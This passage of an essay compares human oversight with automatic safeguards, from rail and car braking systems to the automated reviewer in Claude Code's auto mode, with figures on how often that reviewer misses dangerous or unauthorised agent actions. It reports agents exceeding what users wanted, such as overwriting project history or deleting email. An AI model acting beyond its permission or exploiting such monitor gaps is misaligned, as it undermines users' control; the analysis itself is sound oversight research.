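| Fail-safe default, such as an agent that waits for approval | Anything, because the agent acts only if they approve | Harmless work stops when nobody answers |
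| Dead man's handle | Anything, provided that they let go | The tram stops when a healthy driver relaxes their grip |
| Automatic braking | Notice, judge, decide, begin or complete, for dangers the system recognises | The vehicle sometimes brakes when nothing is wrong |
| Delay before an irreversible action | Notice and respond at once, though they still have to do so before the delay ends | Every harmless action happens late |
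| Limit chosen in advance | Decide and follow through, for dangers they foresaw | The limit also blocks legitimate exceptions |

### When the person does nothing

With a fail-safe default, the system goes into a safe state if no one responds. For example, in Claude Code's auto mode, an automated reviewer checks the agent's actions in place of the user. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and asks the user what to do. Anthropic explains that if the agent is running without a screen where the user can be asked, the software ends the process instead. The drawback is that an agent that gets stuck at midnight may do nothing until morning.

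This default protects people from an overseer who is asleep, but not from one who clicks "approve" without reading. Railways have the same problem with devices that check whether a driver is alert. *The effectiveness of driver vigilance control systems on locomotives* (Haworth, Regan and Larsson, 2000) reviews a system used in New South Wales, Australia, that required a crew member to press a button at least once every 60 seconds. Otherwise a light flashed, a bell rang, and eventually the train braked. In a 1997 collision between two freight trains, the crew passed signals at danger but kept pressing the button until they could no longer avoid the crash. Haworth and colleagues concluded that people can press the button largely automatically, without paying attention.

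A system that monitors the train doesn't have this weakness. *Positive train control*, which many North American railways use, uses a train's speed and weight, the slope of the track and other data to calculate when the train has to start braking. It warns the driver first and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't respond in time, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Positive train control system* (2026). It would still brake the train if the driver had fallen asleep with an arm on the controls.

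However, the system brakes most trains earlier than necessary. The US Federal Railroad Administration says engineers design it so that 99.5% of passenger trains stop before the target, which can make some services less efficient. Suppose stopping distances follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 50 metres. To stop 99.5% of trains in time, the system would have to brake about 129 metres earlier than the average train requires. Raising the share to 99.99% would increase that margin to about 186 metres.

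Automatic control also covers only the situations its designers planned for. In March 2024, three Norfolk Southern trains collided in Pennsylvania, and none of the circumstances in the preliminary report would have triggered positive train control, according to the Associated Press (2024). But most drivers who doze off are approaching a fixed curve or signal, which designers can plan for. The rail regulator ORR reports that since the Croydon accident, every British tram network has either fitted equipment that controls speed and detects inattentive drivers or set a date for doing so.

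### Warning drivers or braking for them

Cars offer a rough test of how much it matters whether a person or a machine completes an intervention. A collision warning helps a driver notice the danger, but the driver still has to brake. Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes if the driver doesn't. Fortune (2022) describes a study of US crash reports in which cars with only a warning had 16% fewer rear-end crashes than cars with neither system, while cars with both had 49% fewer. *Front crash prevention slashes police-reported rear-end crashes* (2016), from IIHS, an American institute funded by insurers, reports reductions of 27% for a warning alone and 50% for automatic braking.

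The pattern is similar for crashes in which cars drift off the road. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), a study by carmakers and the US government, found that a lane warning alone made no significant difference to these crashes, while a warning combined with steering assistance reduced them by 5.3%.

So a large part of the benefit seems to come from the steps after the warning. Many drivers probably responded to the warning, but too late, because a computer can brake much sooner than a person can. The result therefore doesn't mean that drivers froze. The cars with and without automatic braking may also have differed in other ways, and PARTS knew only whether a car had a system, not whether the driver had left it on.

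Automatic braking can create danger by stopping a vehicle for no reason. Svenson, Grove and colleagues recorded 150 American trucks between 2013 and 2015 for *Using Naturalistic Data to Evaluate Heavy Vehicle Crash Avoidance Systems Performance*. The trucks braked automatically 264 times, including nine times for something that was no threat. Eight of those nine false alarms came from one brand, which braked only 30 times in all. About two-thirds of the other brand's brakings came before the driver would have had to react.

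The same trucks also warned drivers about stationary objects, and at least 97% of the warnings the researchers checked were false. Common triggers included bridges over the road and overhead signs. These early systems were designed not to brake for stationary objects. If they had braked whenever they gave a warning, trucks would have stopped on motorways for bridges. A system that is accurate enough to warn a person may therefore make far too many errors to act alone.

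### Should the person back up the machine, or the machine the person?

A person who supervises a self-driving car backs up the machine. Designers can also reverse the roles, so the person drives and the machine takes over if the person gets distracted. *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control* (Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues, 2020) compared the two arrangements in a simulator at Delft University of Technology.

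The 91 participants, all students, drove for less than three minutes while doing a memory task on a laptop beside them. Two groups supervised a car that drove itself. Four groups drove with a backup system that used an eye-tracker to detect when they were looking away, and one group had no automation. Everyone had roughly five seconds to respond to a fallen tree and later roughly two seconds to respond to a stalled motorcycle, and the self-driving car headed straight for both.

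The supervisors did not respond to 16 of 52 obstacles (31%). Keeping a hand on the wheel helped with the tree. Two of the 13 people who did so ignored it, compared with ten of the 13 who had their hands off. Among drivers with a machine as backup, the experimenter noted only three cases out of 102 (3%) of someone hitting an obstacle without trying to avoid it. In five more collisions, nobody could tell whether the driver was aware of the obstacle, but even if all five were unaware, the rate would be 8%. The two groups' rates aren't fully comparable, because the researchers used steering and brake records for the supervisors and the experimenter's observations for the others.

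But the backup didn't make driving safe. Of the 102 encounters, 45 ended in a collision, compared with none of 24 in ordinary driving. In 19 of the collisions, the driver was trying to avoid the obstacle but couldn't regain control from the car. Another 18 involved malfunctions in the experimental system. So although the backup kept people attentive, it prevented some of them from acting on what they had noticed.

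The study also shows how hard it is to avoid needless takeovers. One version of the backup took control whenever the driver looked away for too long. The other did so only if the car was also about to leave the road or hit something, which cut the time under automatic control from 56% to 17%. Cabrall and colleagues conclude that the second version reduced needless takeovers without harming safety, based on time spent off the road and drivers' ratings. But drivers hit 33 of 50 obstacles with the second version and 12 of 52 with the first. The malfunctions make this comparison unreliable, and cars with the first version were often going more slowly, but the collision counts don't support the claim that the second version was as safe.

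Results from a low-fidelity simulator with "slippery" steering can't show which arrangement is better on real roads. But the idea that people stay more attentive when driving than when watching fits the other evidence on monitoring. How well a machine works as a backup depends on how well it shares control. Uber, for example, had switched off the factory emergency brakes in its test car partly because they might conflict with its own system.

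### Delays and limits chosen in advance

Some harmful actions can wait. If a company holds each payment an AI agent makes for a time *D* before sending it, and an overseer looks at the list once every *T* minutes, the chance that the overseer sees a given payment before it goes out is

P(seen in time) = *D* / *T*, up to a maximum of 1

If the overseer checks hourly, a 15-minute delay lets them see a quarter of the payments in time, and an hour's delay lets them see all of them without ever having to react within seconds. A delay doesn't stop legitimate payments, but it makes them all late, and it doesn't help if the overseer looks at the list without reading it.

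Limits chosen in advance let people decide while they are calm and have time to think. In auto mode, the reviewer is designed never to approve some actions, such as sending a user's secrets to an outside service. A user who still wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally, and an organisation can add its own prohibitions (as Anthropic describes). The extra step is a minor inconvenience if such actions are rare, but if the limit keeps blocking ordinary work, users may switch the whole system off.

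People can also make bad decisions in advance. Many Claude Code users had written rules that let the agent run almost any command, and auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules because the commands would bypass the reviewer.

A limit works best when it doesn't depend on the agent remembering it. If Summer Yue's email agent had used an account that could read mail but not delete it, the agent couldn't have deleted anything after losing her instruction.

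### An automated reviewer compared with human testers

In Anthropic's study of permission prompts, the testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands and the automated reviewer blocked 937. The reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers blocked six that the reviewer allowed. By subtraction, the testers and the reviewer both blocked 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
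|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Suppose a company blocked a command whenever *either* the tester or the reviewer objected. It would stop 943 commands, so its catch rate would rise only from 89.0% to 89.6%:

937 / 1,053 ≈ 89.0%, (937 + 6) / 1,053 ≈ 89.6%

The testers added so little partly because they were worse at catching the commands that the reviewer missed. They blocked 5% of those, compared with 15% of the commands that the reviewer also caught. If they had blocked the missed commands at their average rate, they would have caught about 16 instead of six. Some commands were apparently harder for both people and software to catch.

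Every command in this comparison was dangerous, so the catch rate doesn't measure how often the reviewer stops harmless commands. Anthropic reports that in an earlier test on 10,000 real actions by its employees, the reviewer blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. These mistakes usually matter little, since the agent tries another way. But the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

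The reviewer does much worse when the user's permission is ambiguous. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test built around such cases, found a far higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported, particularly because the reviewer doesn't check edits to files within a project. The reviewer missed 81% of unauthorised actions and stopped about 20% of acceptable ones, according to a summary in BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. The testers in Anthropic's study faced *clearly* dangerous commands, so the 89% and 13.6% figures don't show how software and people compare on ambiguous ones.

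Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The difference is in the same direction as in the experiment, but it is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

### What could a rested expert add?

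The testers saw a long run of mostly harmless prompts about code that wasn't theirs, so we can learn little from their results about an expert who is rested, knows the system and sees only a few important cases. If such an expert had reviewed the 116 commands that the reviewer allowed and blocked 60% of them, the combined catch rate would have been about 96%.

Those 116 commands would be hard to get in front of the expert, since the reviewer had passed them as safe. One option is to send the expert whatever the reviewer is unsure about, but the published error rates for Anthropic's two-stage reviewer suggest this would help little. A quick filter flags 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower check then clears most of what the filter flagged, which lowers the share of harmless actions flagged to 0.4% but raises the share of dangerous actions missed to 17%. The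 actions that the filter flags and the second check clears therefore include about 8% of all harmless actions and 10% of all dangerous ones. If the expert reviewed these, dangerous actions would be only about 1.3 times as common among them as in the agent's work as a whole, so the expert would be looking for something almost as rare as before.

It is probably better to choose cases for expert review by what is at stake. An expert who has to approve every change to a company's live customer database, whatever the reviewer's assessment of it, might see five a day. That is few enough to read properly, and a mistake would be serious enough to justify the time. Nobody seems to have measured how many errors experts catch under these conditions. Doing so would require planting dangerous changes in their normal work over several months.

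### Objections to replacing human review

Automating the check may only move the problem up a level. Someone still has to notice when the automated reviewer fails, and because it fails less often than the agent does, watching for failures is even duller. Bainbridge made this point about alarms in 1983. The US Department of Transportation reports that two Florida railways briefly lost positive train control, an automated safety system, when its servers went down in December 2025.

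The best reply is that people can test the reviewer at a time of their choosing instead of watching it live. They can give it thousands of planted commands and study what it missed. A person would get bored or suspicious during such a test, but the reviewer's block rate stayed the same however long a session lasted. If the reviewer stops working, a fail-safe default can stop the agent. These measures don't cover failures that nobody thought to test for, but a person watching live would probably miss many of those too.

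A more serious worry is that the check may fail in the same cases as the system it checks. Claude Code's agent and its reviewer are both Claude models, so they may miss the same problems. Anthropic tries to limit this by showing the reviewer only what the user wrote and what the agent is trying to do. It hides the agent's own messages so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to approve an action.

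This prevents persuasion, but it can't correct a misunderstanding that both models share. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. The user has an advantage over any second model because they know what they meant. But adding a person doesn't fully solve the problem, since the testers did worst on the commands the reviewer missed.

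Anthropic still advises users to review Claude's actions themselves, rather than rely only on the reviewer, when Claude is making high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems a company's customers depend on. This is reasonable even if the reviewer is more accurate than most people, because a second check is more useful when a single miss could be disastrous. The user can also let the agent wait while they read.

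The last objection, which many people share, is that a human being should decide whether to send someone to prison, dismiss an employee or kill an enemy soldier, even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. They may want someone who can be held to account, or believe that a person is owed a hearing from another person. EU data protection law partly reflects this view by giving people a qualified right not to be subject to purely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects.

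A better error rate can't answer that objection, but automatic safeguards are often compatible with it. Software can hold back a dismissal letter until a manager has read the file, and the manager still decides. Most such decisions can wait for hours or days, so reserving them for people doesn't require anyone to act within seconds. But the safeguard isn't always neutral. If software blocks a welfare payment until an official reviews it, the software has in effect made the first decision, and the claimant goes without money in the meantime.
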